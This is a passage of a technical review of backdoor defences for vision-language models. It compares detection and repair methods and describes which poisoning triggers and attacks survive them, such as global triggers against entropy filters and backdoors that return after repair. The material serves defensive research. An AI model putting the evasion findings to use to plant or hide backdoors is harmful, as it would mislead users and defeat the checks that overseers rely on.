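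The InternVL results are harder to explain. On RSVQA, BYE missed only two of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the retrained model still gave the target response, "Backdoor Attack!", to 7.18% of triggered images. Two examples among about 9,000 should not be enough to plant a patch backdoor, and a clean model would not write that response about a satellite photograph. Perhaps the second round of fine-tuning started from the backdoored weights instead of the original model. Rong and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

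They also varied the trigger on LLaVA. The remaining ASR was 0.19% with the square at random positions and 0.04% with a checkerboard pattern, although precision for the checkerboard fell to 80.10%. All the triggers they tried were small patches, including those in a test with several triggers per image.

### Disturbing pixels and disturbing attention

BYE helps a company that holds the training data. Zhang and colleagues designed CleanSight for someone who has only the finished model, and they began by comparing two ways of disrupting a backdoor at test time. One was spatial transformation of the image, with increasing intensity. The other left the image alone and mixed the model's attention over it with a flat pattern:

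a′ₜ = (1 − λ)·aₜ + λ·ā

where ā is the average weight on a visual token and λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely flat).

Changing the pixels worked on a backdoored CLIP model, but on LLaVA it reduced the ASR only slightly. Flattening LLaVA's attention reduced the ASR quickly, and at λ = 1 the backdoor no longer worked. This shows that LLaVA must give the trigger's tokens extra weight for the attack to succeed. Four tokens that held 80% of the attention to the image, for example, would hold only 0.7% after complete flattening. The comparison does not show which disturbance is stronger at equal size, because the two intensity scales have no common unit.

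Flattening would also hide the objects a question is about, so it is not a practical defence. CleanSight intervenes only on queries that look poisoned.

### CleanSight: attention to the image and to the question

In the middle layers of a clean model, the image usually receives much less attention than the text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this. Attention to the image rises sharply, attention to the question falls, and the visual tokens that gain most lie over the trigger. They call this attention stealing, and CleanSight detects and blocks it in five steps:

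1. In layers 10, 11 and 12, compute for each head the ratio S = (total attention to visual tokens) / (total attention to the question's tokens). With 32 heads per layer, this gives 96 ratios.
2. Do this for 200 clean examples, and record the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each ratio.
3. For a new query with ratios sₖ, compute its distance from the clean examples, D = √(Σₖ ((sₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²).
4. Treat the query as poisoned if D exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean examples' distances.
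5. For a poisoned query, find every visual token to which any head in layer 12 gives more than 0.0001 of its attention. Block attention to those tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the answer.

For the clean examples, D² averages 96, so a typical distance D is about 10. If a trigger raised every ratio by three standard deviations, D would be about 31. The formula squares each difference, so unusually low ratios increase D as much as unusually high ones.

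Detection using a separate ratio for each attention head was nearly perfect from layer 10 to layer 24, and more robust than detection using an average over heads. Zhang and colleagues start at layer 10 because earlier research on LLaVA found that the image begins to influence the text there. The researchers in that earlier work blocked attention from image to text one layer at a time and measured how much worse the answers became. A defender with a different model would have to repeat this analysis.

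The attacks are the same ones that the pixel purifiers mostly failed to stop. Without a defence, their ASR is at least 98%.

| Attack | VQAv2: ASR | VQAv2: clean before | VQAv2: clean after | COCO: ASR | COCO: clean before | COCO: clean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 62.89 | 62.63 | 0 | 135.70 | 133.28 |
| Blended | 0 | 67.06 | 68.36 | 0 | 125.39 | 123.99 |
| ISSBA | 0 | 65.49 | 63.02 | 0 | 125.07 | 124.61 |
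| WaNet | 0 | 68.10 | 68.10 | 0.39 | 126.88 | 126.88 |
| TrojVLM | 3.14 | 68.36 | 65.46 | 0 | 125.98 | 123.66 |
| VLOOD | 0 | 53.65 | 64.97 | 0.39 | 104.13 | 102.60 |

On two further datasets, OKVQA and Flickr8k, the ASR never exceeded 4.74%. CleanSight also reduced the ASR to zero on the larger LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL and four sizes of Qwen3-VL. InstructBLIP has the same kind of visual tokens as BLIP-2, so the method does not need tokens that correspond neatly to positions in the image.

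CleanSight also works when far less than half of the training data is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the Blended attack succeeded 87.5% of the time without a defence and 2.7% of the time with CleanSight.

Clean scores on VQAv2 and COCO fall by at most three points. Under VLOOD, the clean score appears to rise by 11 points on VQAv2, which is probably an error, and to fall by 13 points on OKVQA, from 66.54 to 53.26. If the two undefended scores have been swapped between the datasets, both changes are less than two points. On Flickr8k, however, the clean score under VLOOD falls from 104.16 to 85.91, so the claim that clean performance stays almost identical does not hold everywhere.

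### How selective the pruning is

Pruning a random 90% of the visual tokens leaves the attack success rate near 100%, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right tokens to prune is crucial.

The BadNets trigger is 30 pixels wide and touches between 9 and 16 of LLaVA's squares, depending on the resolution at which the attacker adds it. Random pruning would remove all of those tokens in 19% to 39% of images, but the ASR stayed at exactly 100%. By layer 12, other visual tokens must therefore also carry the trigger's signal, so a defence that removed only the tokens over the trigger would sometimes fail.

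CleanSight may succeed because it removes far more than the patch. Its pruning threshold is 0.0001, so a single head that spreads just 6% of its attention evenly over the image exceeds the threshold at every visual token, which is enough to block the whole image. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.001, which an even spread would exceed only if the head gave the image 58% of its attention.

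A model could still answer many questions with the image blocked from layer 13 onwards, because by then the text tokens have absorbed some of the image's content. Zhang and colleagues traced the probability of the next word through the layers. On clean inputs, the correct answer became more probable from layer 11, while on triggered inputs the attacker's target overtook it only in layers 24 to 32. Blocking the image between those points could stop the attack and preserve much of the answer.

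Pruning every query instead of only the suspicious ones lowered clean VQAv2 scores by 9 to 14 points, which fits this account. An obvious control is to block all visual tokens after layer 12 for flagged queries. If this gave the same ASR and answers as CleanSight's pruning, the defence would depend mainly on the detector, and the search for trigger tokens would add little.

### PurMM: blanking the tokens that receive most attention

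Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, also work at test time, but they have no detector and need no clean examples. They observed that attention to a triggered image looks normal in shallow layers and concentrates on the trigger in deeper ones, and named this attention hijacking. Their method treats every image the same way:

1. Run the model once. In each layer, average the attention over the heads, then compute the average attention that each visual token receives from the tokens after it.
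2. Sort the visual tokens into clusters by this average, and mark the cluster with the highest mean. Combine the marked tokens from all layers.
3. Keep every token marked in the deeper half of the layers. Keep a token marked only in a shallow layer if it lies within the 3 × 3 block of squares around one of those deep-layer tokens.
4. Replace the vectors of the remaining marked tokens with zeros before they enter the language model, and generate the answer again.

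The third step protects ordinary image content. Shallow layers mark many tokens unrelated to a trigger, and blanking all of them would damage the answer.

The tests use the same central black square and poisoning rate as BYE's tests. Recovery is the score on triggered images after purification, measured against the correct answers.

| Model and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean before | Clean after | Recovery |
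|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55 | 0.84 | 87.26 | 84.63 | 83.94 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40 | 4.04 | 82.30 | 80.07 | 72.56 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.00 | 5.40 | 71.23 | 66.22 | 65.37 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47 | 8.53 | 97.92 | 90.33 | not reported |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07 | 31.52 | 97.21 | 93.94 | not reported |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.50 | 27.30 | 47.84 | 46.19 | not reported |

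The recovery scores are the strongest part of this evidence. Purification raises LLaVA's score on triggered ScienceQA questions from 0.35% to nearly its score on clean ones. Without the filter in the third step, recovery falls to 75.81% on ScienceQA and from 65.37 to 47.53 on Flickr30k.

PurMM lowers clean performance more than CleanSight does. Its clustering always produces a top cluster, so PurMM blanks part of every image. On LLaVA, the drop is about the same as from blanking a random 20% of the visual tokens, which gave clean scores of 84.37, 81.92 and 68.77 on the three datasets.

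PurMM is much weaker on InternVL, possibly because InternVL divides an image into tiles according to the image's resolution, whereas PurMM's 3 × 3 blocks are designed for a single square grid of visual tokens. Jiang and colleagues tested only local triggers. A logo that blended into the picture was harder to remove than a black square, with an ASR of 5.80% on ScienceQA.

The method also has to run the model twice. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which introduces a competing method that repairs weights, timed both test-time defences on LLaVA-1.5. PurMM increased the time per query by 219% and CleanSight by 50%.

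### Attention collapse and attention stealing

Collapse and stealing are separate changes, although one trigger can cause both. The table below gives hypothetical attention patterns in which the system tokens receive 20% of the attention and the rest goes to the image and the question.

| Pattern | Attention to image | Image-to-question ratio | Entropy, normalised | Entropy, raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
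| Neither | 20%, spread evenly | 0.33 | 6.36 | 1.59 |
| Collapse only | 20%, on four tokens | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| Stealing only | 70%, spread evenly | 7.0 | 6.36 | 4.70 |
| Both | 70%, on four tokens | 7.0 | 1.39 | 1.22 |

BYE should miss a trigger that only steals attention, and CleanSight should miss one that only collapses it. The last column shows why BYE needs to normalise the attention weights. With raw weights, stealing raises the entropy and collapse lowers it, so an image with a trigger that does both is hard to tell from a clean one.

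Zhang and colleagues argue that attention stealing activates the backdoor, because the backdoor fails to activate when they block the tokens that receive the most attention. But the trigger can reach the language model only through visual tokens, so blocking the ones that carry it would stop the attack whether or not attention stealing is the cause.

Their flattening experiment is better evidence because every token remains available, but it seems to favour collapse. Averaging the weights within the image removes the concentration on the trigger but leaves the image's total share of attention unchanged, at least in the layer where it happens. If taking attention from the question were enough to activate the backdoor, the attack should still have worked. The opposite experiment would scale down all attention to the image while keeping its pattern. If the attack still worked, the loss of attention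 to the question would be a side effect.

The studies also differ on which layers reveal a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues find normal attention in shallow layers, and CleanSight works best from the middle layers onwards. But *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the clearest anomaly in the first layer, and on images without a trigger. It compares a suspect model with the developer's official version on a small clean dataset, and flags the suspect model if the entropy of its attention to the image differs enough. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 98.5% across two models (LLaVA and Otter) and three attacks.

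Both findings can be true, because Jiang and colleagues compare two kinds of image in one model, while Ge and colleagues compare two models on the same images. But Ge and colleagues' finding undermines Jiang and colleagues' explanation that backdoored models perform well on clean images because their shallow layers are unaffected.

### Global triggers

A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't draw the model's attention to a single place. In heatmaps from *BackdoorVLM*, a patch produced a sharp peak, while the response to a blended picture was more spread out. An entropy filter should therefore have trouble with global triggers, and Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) confirmed in *TCAP* that BYE does. They compared it with their own filter, TCAP, on ScienceQA with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives F1 scores for finding the poisoned examples.

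| Attack | InternVL2.5: BYE | InternVL2.5: TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT: BYE | LLaVA-NeXT: TCAP | Qwen3-VL: BYE | Qwen3-VL: TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.87 | 100.00 | 6.71 | 99.92 | 25.05 | 96.43 |
| Blended | 0.00 | 98.34 | 2.82 | 98.85 | 15.88 | 95.04 |
| SIG | 9.94 | 92.11 | 7.72 | 89.74 | 9.80 | 86.81 |
| WaNet | 4.01 | 99.20 | 8.44 | 81.64 | 16.64 | 93.41 |
| FTrojan | 9.58 | 85.24 | 9.20 | 88.23 | 17.30 | 82.93 |

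Discarding half of the examples at random would score about 17, so BYE is no better than chance against any of the four global triggers. A blended trigger sometimes gives poisoned images higher entropy than clean ones, and BYE then discards the clean group. For Blended on LLaVA-NeXT, the precision and recall imply that about 550 of 6,218 examples remained and that 97% of these were poisoned. The retrained model gave the target response to every triggered image and answered none of the clean questions correctly.

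BYE fails against BadNets on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, and the spread of a global trigger cannot explain this because BadNets uses a patch. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models do not necessarily show attention collapse even with patch triggers. CleanSight's success on Qwen3-VL suggests that the image's share of attention is still a usable signal in that model, although Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their data and trained a different part of the model.

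TCAP also measures shares of attention, recording for each head how the first answer position divides its attention among the system tokens, the image and the question. Liu and colleagues found that, on triggered inputs, some heads shift attention from the system tokens to the image, while others do the reverse. The term "stealing" therefore describes only some of the heads. CleanSight can use both kinds of head because its distance counts unusually low ratios as well as unusually high ones.

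TCAP looks for heads in the last eight layers whose attention to the system tokens splits the data into distinct groups, picks the ten with the clearest split and combines their votes on each example. The number of heads matters a great deal for faint triggers. On LLaVA-NeXT, the F1 score for SIG was 1.43 with six heads, 62.10 with eight and 89.74 with ten. A defender facing an unknown trigger would not have these scores when choosing the number.

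CleanSight reduced the ASR of Blended and WaNet to zero on VQAv2, which shows that attention can reveal triggers that are not local. Zhang and colleagues' maps for a global trigger have peaks that coincide with parts of the trigger pattern. But the team needed a lower pruning threshold for Blended than for the other attacks because its signal was spread over more tokens. When the defence prunes most of the image, it is less accurate to say that it finds the trigger.

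### Why TrojVLM is harder to neutralise

TrojVLM uses a patch, which should suit all these methods, but it inserts its target text into an otherwise correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its ASR under CleanSight was zero on COCO and 3% to 5% on the other three datasets. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports worse results on 512 COCO images, where TrojVLM's ASR was 11.7% under CleanSight and 50.0% under PurMM. Both defences reduced another attack's ASR from 99.41% to zero on the same images.

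Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the cause is TrojVLM's second loss, which Lyu and colleagues added to preserve the meaning of the caption. They suggest that the trigger shifts the model's attention only mildly because the model has to keep describing the picture. The retest instead attributes the result to the random position of the target phrase, which would make the anomaly less pronounced. Neither study tests its explanation.

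Position alone is unlikely to be the full explanation, because VLOOD also inserts its target into the answer, yet CleanSight reduced its success rate to between 0% and 2.18% on the four datasets.

When attention is measured may also matter. A model that replaces its whole answer with a fixed sentence must respond to the trigger at the first word. A TrojVLM caption may begin "a brown dog runs", and the model needs the trigger only when it reaches the target text. CleanSight makes one decision for each image and question, apparently before the model has generated most of the answer. PurMM averages the attention from all later tokens, so a brief peak at one or two positions has little effect on the result.

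Recording the attention at every word of a TrojVLM caption would help settle this. If the shift is mild throughout, Zhang and colleagues' conjecture gains support. If it is strong but confined to the target phrase, CleanSight could repeat its check at each word and block the trigger's tokens as soon as the peak appears.

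## Repairing the weights of a model already trained

CleanSight and PurMM leave the backdoor in the model's weights, so they must run on every query. A defender with access to the weights can instead repair them once, after which the model needs no more computation to run than before.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean examples and hope that the model forgets the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why this can fail. They studied small image and speech classifiers whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive. Some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but output zero on every clean example. These neurons don't affect the clean loss, so their gradients are zero and fine-tuning leaves their weights as the attacker set them. In their tests, fine-tuning removed a backdoor from a face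 recogniser, but only cut the ASR from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector.

Even where the gradients are not exactly zero, they may be too small to change the weights much. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests that this happens because a backdoored model already fits the clean data well. In one of its tests, 100 epochs on 5% of the training data lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. According to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), moving the weights further from their starting point helps. For an MLLM's adapter, however, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a mild repair may leave the backdoor working, while an aggressive one may damage the alignment between images and text.

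### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning removes the inactive neurons first:

1. Run the model on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

This lowered the attack success rate to 2.0% on the speech recogniser and 28.8% on the traffic-sign detector, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

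Pruning misses a backdoor that uses neurons that ordinary inputs also activate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such an attack by pruning the inactive neurons first, training the backdoor into the rest, and then restoring the pruned neurons as decoys. On the face recogniser, pruning alone stopped this attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. The final fine-tuning step did stop it, because clean images activate the shared neurons, so gradient descent can change them.

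Fine-Pruning is unreliable on MLLMs. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Fine-Pruning with 1,000 clean examples cut the ASR of BadNets on LLaVA-1.5 captions from 99.41% to 0.59%, but left Blended at 86.91%. In *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning with 100 clean examples both left an average ASR of at least 94.8% against triggers that included a word or sentence in the instruction.

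### Fragile adapters

Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), which Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026, perturbs the adapter to find channels to repair. They first compared one clean LLaVA-1.5 adapter with three backdoored ones, using 64 clean examples from each of COCO and VQAv2. For each example, they multiplied every weight and bias by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, choosing the factors by gradient ascent to maximise the loss. As ε grew from 0.01 to 0.10, the loss rose more in all three backdoored adapters than in the clean one, a pattern they call projection fragility.

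Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, had found the same weakness in small classifiers. When they disturbed a backdoored classifier's neurons, it assigned most of the images it misclassified to the attacker's class, even though no trigger was present. They attribute this to the disturbance activating neurons that are normally inactive on clean images. Liu and colleagues measured only the loss, so it is unknown whether a disturbed MLLM also starts writing the target output. Their experiment also included only one clean adapter, so it does not show how much fragility varies between ordinary training runs.

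### Scoring, selecting and restoring channels

Each output channel of a linear layer has a row of weights and a bias. PSR multiplies the output of channel i by θᵢ·(1 + δᵢ), where θᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 and δᵢ is a disturbance between −ε and ε. If L(θ, δ) is the loss on clean examples, the method alternates between two problems:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(θ, δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

minimise over θ: L(θ, δ*) + 0.5·L(θ, 0) + 0.006·Σᵢ θᵢ

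The second term protects performance without any disturbance, and the third lowers every score unless the clean loss resists. The full procedure is:

1. Freeze the model's weights and set every score to 1.
2. Take two steps of gradient ascent on δ, with ε = 0.016.
3. Take one step of gradient descent on θ. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 rounds.
4. In each layer, select the 30% of channels with the lowest scores.
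5. Replace their weights and biases with those of the original pretrained adapter, and discard θ and δ.

Suppose a layer has ten channels with these scores:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

PSR restores channels 5, 8 and 2 to their values in the original adapter. If fine-tuning changed channel 5's weights from (0.3, −0.1) to (0.9, −0.2) and its bias from 0 to 0.1, the repaired model uses (0.3, −0.1) and 0. The other seven channels keep their fine-tuned values, including any part of the backdoor those values encode. PSR would still restore three channels in a second layer whose scores were all above 0.95, because it selects channels separately for each layer.

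### What the scores measure

Liu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of fragility, but a short calculation casts doubt on this. Let Gᵢ be the derivative of the clean loss with respect to θᵢ when there is no disturbance. For small ε, the worst disturbance pushes each channel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so

L(θ, δ*) ≈ L(θ, 0) + ε·Σᵢ θᵢ·|Gᵢ|

Substituting this into the objective gives

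1.5·L(θ, 0) + Σᵢ θᵢ·(0.016·|Gᵢ| + 0.006)

The fragility term is larger than the constant penalty only if |Gᵢ| exceeds 0.375. LLaVA's adapter has 8,192 output channels, 4,096 in each layer. If |Gᵢ| averaged 0.375, the disturbance would raise the loss by about 0.016 × 0.375 × 8,192 = 49, whereas a model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.4. The constant penalty must therefore be much larger than the fragility term for a typical channel.

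If clean examples do not use a channel, the constant penalty lowers its score by 0.06 × 0.006 per round (0.06 is the learning rate), or 0.36 over 1,000 rounds. The score of a channel that matters to clean captions falls less, because lowering it would raise the clean loss. The ranking may therefore mainly show which channels matter least for the clean examples, which is close to the idea behind Fine-Pruning. The disturbance could still matter indirectly, since changing all the channels at once also changes each Gᵢ. Running PSR with ε set to zero would show how much the disturbance contributes, but Liu and colleagues do not report this test.

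### Attack success on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL

The main experiments cover two models (LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL), two tasks (COCO captions and VQAv2 questions) and six attacks, which makes 24 combinations. In each case, the attacker trained only the adapter, and PSR used 256 clean examples. PSR reduced the ASR from at least 90.64% to at most 1.70% across all combinations.

This table gives the ASR on COCO. Random restoration returns the same number of channels per layer to their original values but selects them at random.

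| Attack | LLaVA: clean fine-tuning | LLaVA: random | LLaVA: PSR | Qwen: clean fine-tuning | Qwen: random | Qwen: PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.36 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 99.32 | 53.52 | 0.90 |
| Blended | 0.00 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 16.40 | 1.70 |
| ISSBA | 1.82 | 20.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.32 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 0.00 | 16.92 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 47.58 | 0.04 |
| TrojVLM | 93.46 | 3.40 | 1.60 | 97.30 | 67.82 | 0.32 |
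| VLOOD | 98.68 | 34.08 | 0.28 | 91.76 | 22.38 | 0.00 |

Clean fine-tuning either removes the backdoor or barely weakens it. On COCO, the three attacks that survive all use a patch and keep an ASR above 91%, while the three that disappear alter the whole image. This pattern does not hold generally, because Blended also alters the whole image and still had an ASR of 89.68% on VQAv2 with Qwen3-VL after clean fine-tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports 93.16% for Blended on LLaVA captions, where Liu and colleagues report 0.00%. The result evidently depends on details of the training, which makes clean fine-tuning hard to rely on.

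The other two baselines rank channels by older criteria. One uses the average activation on clean examples, as Fine-Pruning does. The other uses CLP, the method Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They reason that a channel that detects a small trigger must react strongly to small changes in its input. For a linear layer, the length of the channel's weight row limits this reaction. A row (3, 4) has length 5, so an input change of size 1 can alter the output by at most 5. CLP needs no data and prunes every channel whose limit is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the layer's mean.

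Liu and colleagues changed both methods so that they select as many channels as PSR and restore them instead of pruning them. These are average ASRs over the six attacks, calculated from their results:

| Model and task | Clean fine-tuning | Random | Fine-Pruning style | CLP style | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 48.9 | 12.9 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
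| Qwen, COCO | 48.1 | 41.0 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, VQAv2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 0.2 |

On LLaVA, the CLP-style method performs nearly as well as PSR without needing clean data or optimisation, and it has a higher CIDEr score on COCO under all six attacks. On Qwen3-VL captions, however, every way of choosing channels except the learned scores leaves a usable backdoor.

These baselines are weak evidence of how well the original methods work. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, CLP and Wu and Wang's method were run as real pruning on Qwen3-VL, and both left the ASR above 93% for every attack.

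### Why random restoration works so well

On LLaVA captions, restoring random channels lowers the average ASR from 96.1% to 12.9%, and PSR lowers it to 0.8%. Restoring random channels achieves 87% of PSR's reduction, compared with 57% on Qwen3-VL captions. Against BadNets on LLaVA, random channels do slightly better than PSR.

One reason may be that a backdoor needs many channels to work together. If its signal passes through one channel in the first layer and one in the second, and 30% of the channels in each layer return to their original values, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of these pairs keep their fine-tuned values in both layers. Qwen3-VL's layer-by-layer results are consistent with this explanation. Restoring channels only in the first layers of its adapter modules left an ASR of at least 82.74%, and restoring them only in the second layers left at least 31.30%, while restoring them in both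 left at most 1.70%. An older defence for text models, *Fine-mixing* (2022), also resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values before fine-tuning on clean data.

A single random draw can mislead, however, and Liu and colleagues do not report repeated draws. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, a related control removed three random directions from the update to LLaVA's weights. Over five draws, the ASR for BadNets had a mean of 70.7% and a standard deviation of 39.2 points. Results should vary less when the draw covers more than a thousand channels per layer, but repeating the draw a few times would show whether 0.66% is typical.

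### The cost of restoration

Restoring a channel's original weights also erases what the channel learned about the task. On COCO, PSR lowers Qwen3-VL's CIDEr score from 128.38 to 124.42 under BadNets. The largest drop is 4.71 points, under Blended, while under WaNet the score rises by 4.38. Setting the selected channels to zero instead lowers the score far more. Under BadNets, the score falls to 107.89, about 17 points lower than when the original weights are restored.

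Liu and colleagues varied the share of restored channels from 10% to 50% in captioning tests on Qwen3-VL. Restoring a larger share lowered both the ASR and the CIDEr score. Restoring every channel brings back the original model, which has an ASR of zero and a CIDEr score of 68.84. Much of the drop in CIDEr probably reflects the original model's longer captions, which CIDEr penalises. Liu and colleagues recommend restoring 30% of channels, but a defender who chose the share by clean scores alone would restore fewer.

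PSR did worst on question answering under VLOOD. The attack had already damaged LLaVA, whose VQAv2 accuracy was 41.60% before any repair, compared with about 74% under the other attacks. PSR reduced it to 26.57%. On Qwen3-VL, accuracy was 49.00% before the repair and 53.66% after, still far below the usual 80%. The Fine-Pruning-style baseline did much better, with 40.19% on LLaVA and 72.58% on Qwen3-VL, and left an ASR of no more than 2.26%. That baseline also fine-tunes the channels it does not restore, so a short round of clean training after PSR might recover some of the lost accuracy. A buyer would probably reject a model this badly damaged anyway. Under the other five attacks, PSR lowered VQAv2 accuracy by at most two points.

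### Trusted originals and backdoors outside the adapter

PSR works only if the defender can trust the original adapter. If the published model already contains the backdoor, restoration copies the attacker's weights back in. PSR changes only the adapter, so it does not alter a backdoored image encoder like the one in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025).

OrthoPurify, the method introduced in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also needs the original weights but can repair other parts of the model. For each weight matrix W, it computes the change ΔW from the original. It then fine-tunes the original for eight steps on 64 clean examples and compares the ten strongest directions of the two changes. Directions in the suspect model that lie more than 50° from the clean ones form the columns of a matrix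 D, and the repair removes them:

W_repaired = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

The ASR was zero in all 24 main tests, which used the same models, tasks and types of attack as PSR's. It was also zero when the attacker had trained all of LLaVA. For a backdoor in the image encoder alone, the ASR fell from 96.88% to 6.84%. But the repair also lowered the VQAv2 score of a LLaVA model without a backdoor from 71.03 to 66.93.

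Wei and colleagues repair models without a trusted original. They planted backdoors in the language model and adapter together, and found that a trigger makes a token's vector turn more sharply from one deep layer to the next. Their method, RACER, measures this turn as 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁), where hₗ is the vector at layer l. It searches for a small change to the input that increases this turn, then fine-tunes the model to resist it. Over 36 combinations of model, attack and target, RACER cut the average ASR from 98.6% to 1.1%. This result depends on giving text tokens more weight than image tokens. With equal weights, refusal backdoors on LLaVA kept an average ASR of 83.5%.

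### Whether the backdoor is gone

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but traces of the backdoor may remain in the weights, as *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on text-only models by fine-tuning repaired versions on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the standard repairs, including Fine-Pruning. Planting the backdoor in a clean model with the same five examples took two epochs.

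The difference matters to an owner who fine-tunes a repaired model again on outside data. On LLaVA, models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the ASR of those repaired with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. Liu and colleagues tested PSR against attackers who trained the original backdoor to survive it, but not against poisoning after the repair. PSR leaves 70% of the adapter's channels unchanged, so they may still hold enough of the backdoor to speed up its return.

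## Comparing clean performance and attack success across studies

The table below gives one result for each of the main defences, with ZIP representing the image purifiers. The trigger is a patch in each case. The change in clean score is a percentage of the undefended model's score, so a fall from 135.7 to 133.3 is −1.8%.

| Defence | Model and part tuned | Dataset | Data poisoned | Clean data needed | Clean score | ASR before → after | Extra cost |
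|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based cross-view | OpenFlamingo | COCO | 5% | None | −9.6% | 98.9 → 48.7 | About double the training |
| RobustIT | Otter: adapter, embedding and decoding layers | Flickr30k | 1% | None | +6.4% | 13.9 → 0.0 | 14% more training time |
| BYE | LLaVA-1.5: LoRA | ScienceQA | 10% | None | −2.3% | 97.3 → 0.05 | A second fine-tuning |
| PurMM | LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 10% | None | −3.0% | 99.6 → 0.8 | 219% more time per query |
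| Trap on Text | LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 10% | None | Under 0.1% | Over 91 → at most 0.3 | About double the work per query |
| ZIP | LLaVA-1.5: adapter | COCO | Half of 3,000 | None | −7.3% | 99.2 → 34.3 | About 1 second per image |
| CleanSight | LLaVA-1.5: adapter | COCO | Half of 3,000 | 200 examples | −1.8% | 99.2 → 0 | 50% more time per query |
| PSR | LLaVA-1.5: adapter | COCO | Not stated | 256 examples and the original adapter | −0.1% | 99.4 → 0.8 | One repair, nothing per query |

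For the patch-based cross-view defence, the change in clean performance almost certainly comes from models trained without poison, while the attack success rate (ASR) comes from a poisoned model. The figures for Trap on Text are limits that held in every main test. The query times for PurMM and CleanSight come from the study that introduced OrthoPurify.

### Why the rows do not form a ranking

RobustIT and CleanSight have the lowest remaining ASR in the table. However, the patch in RobustIT's test worked only 13.9% of the time without the defence, while the attack that CleanSight stopped almost always worked.

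Attacks called BadNets can differ widely in design and success rate. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a white square of 20 × 20 pixels and added 250 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones. On Llama-3.2-Vision, with questions from VQAv2, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time when the square was in a fixed corner but 87% to 90% of the time when it was placed at random. On LLaVA-1.5 it succeeded less than 3% of the time with either placement. *BackdoorVLM* used a 30 × 30 square of noise at a similar poisoning rate, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 99% of the triggered inputs.

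The poisoning rates differ more than the numbers of poisoned examples. CleanSight's test used 1,500 poisoned examples, Fang and colleagues used about 1,160, and BYE's ScienceQA test used 622. The number of poisoned examples does not reliably predict attack success either. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 30 in 3,000, the patch still worked every time without a defence and never with CleanSight. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 patched images among about 20,000 produced no refusals. The two experiments trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5 and placed the patch differently. Even within Zhang and colleagues' tests, ISSBA succeeded more often with 30 poisoned examples (57.0%) than with 300 (37.1%).

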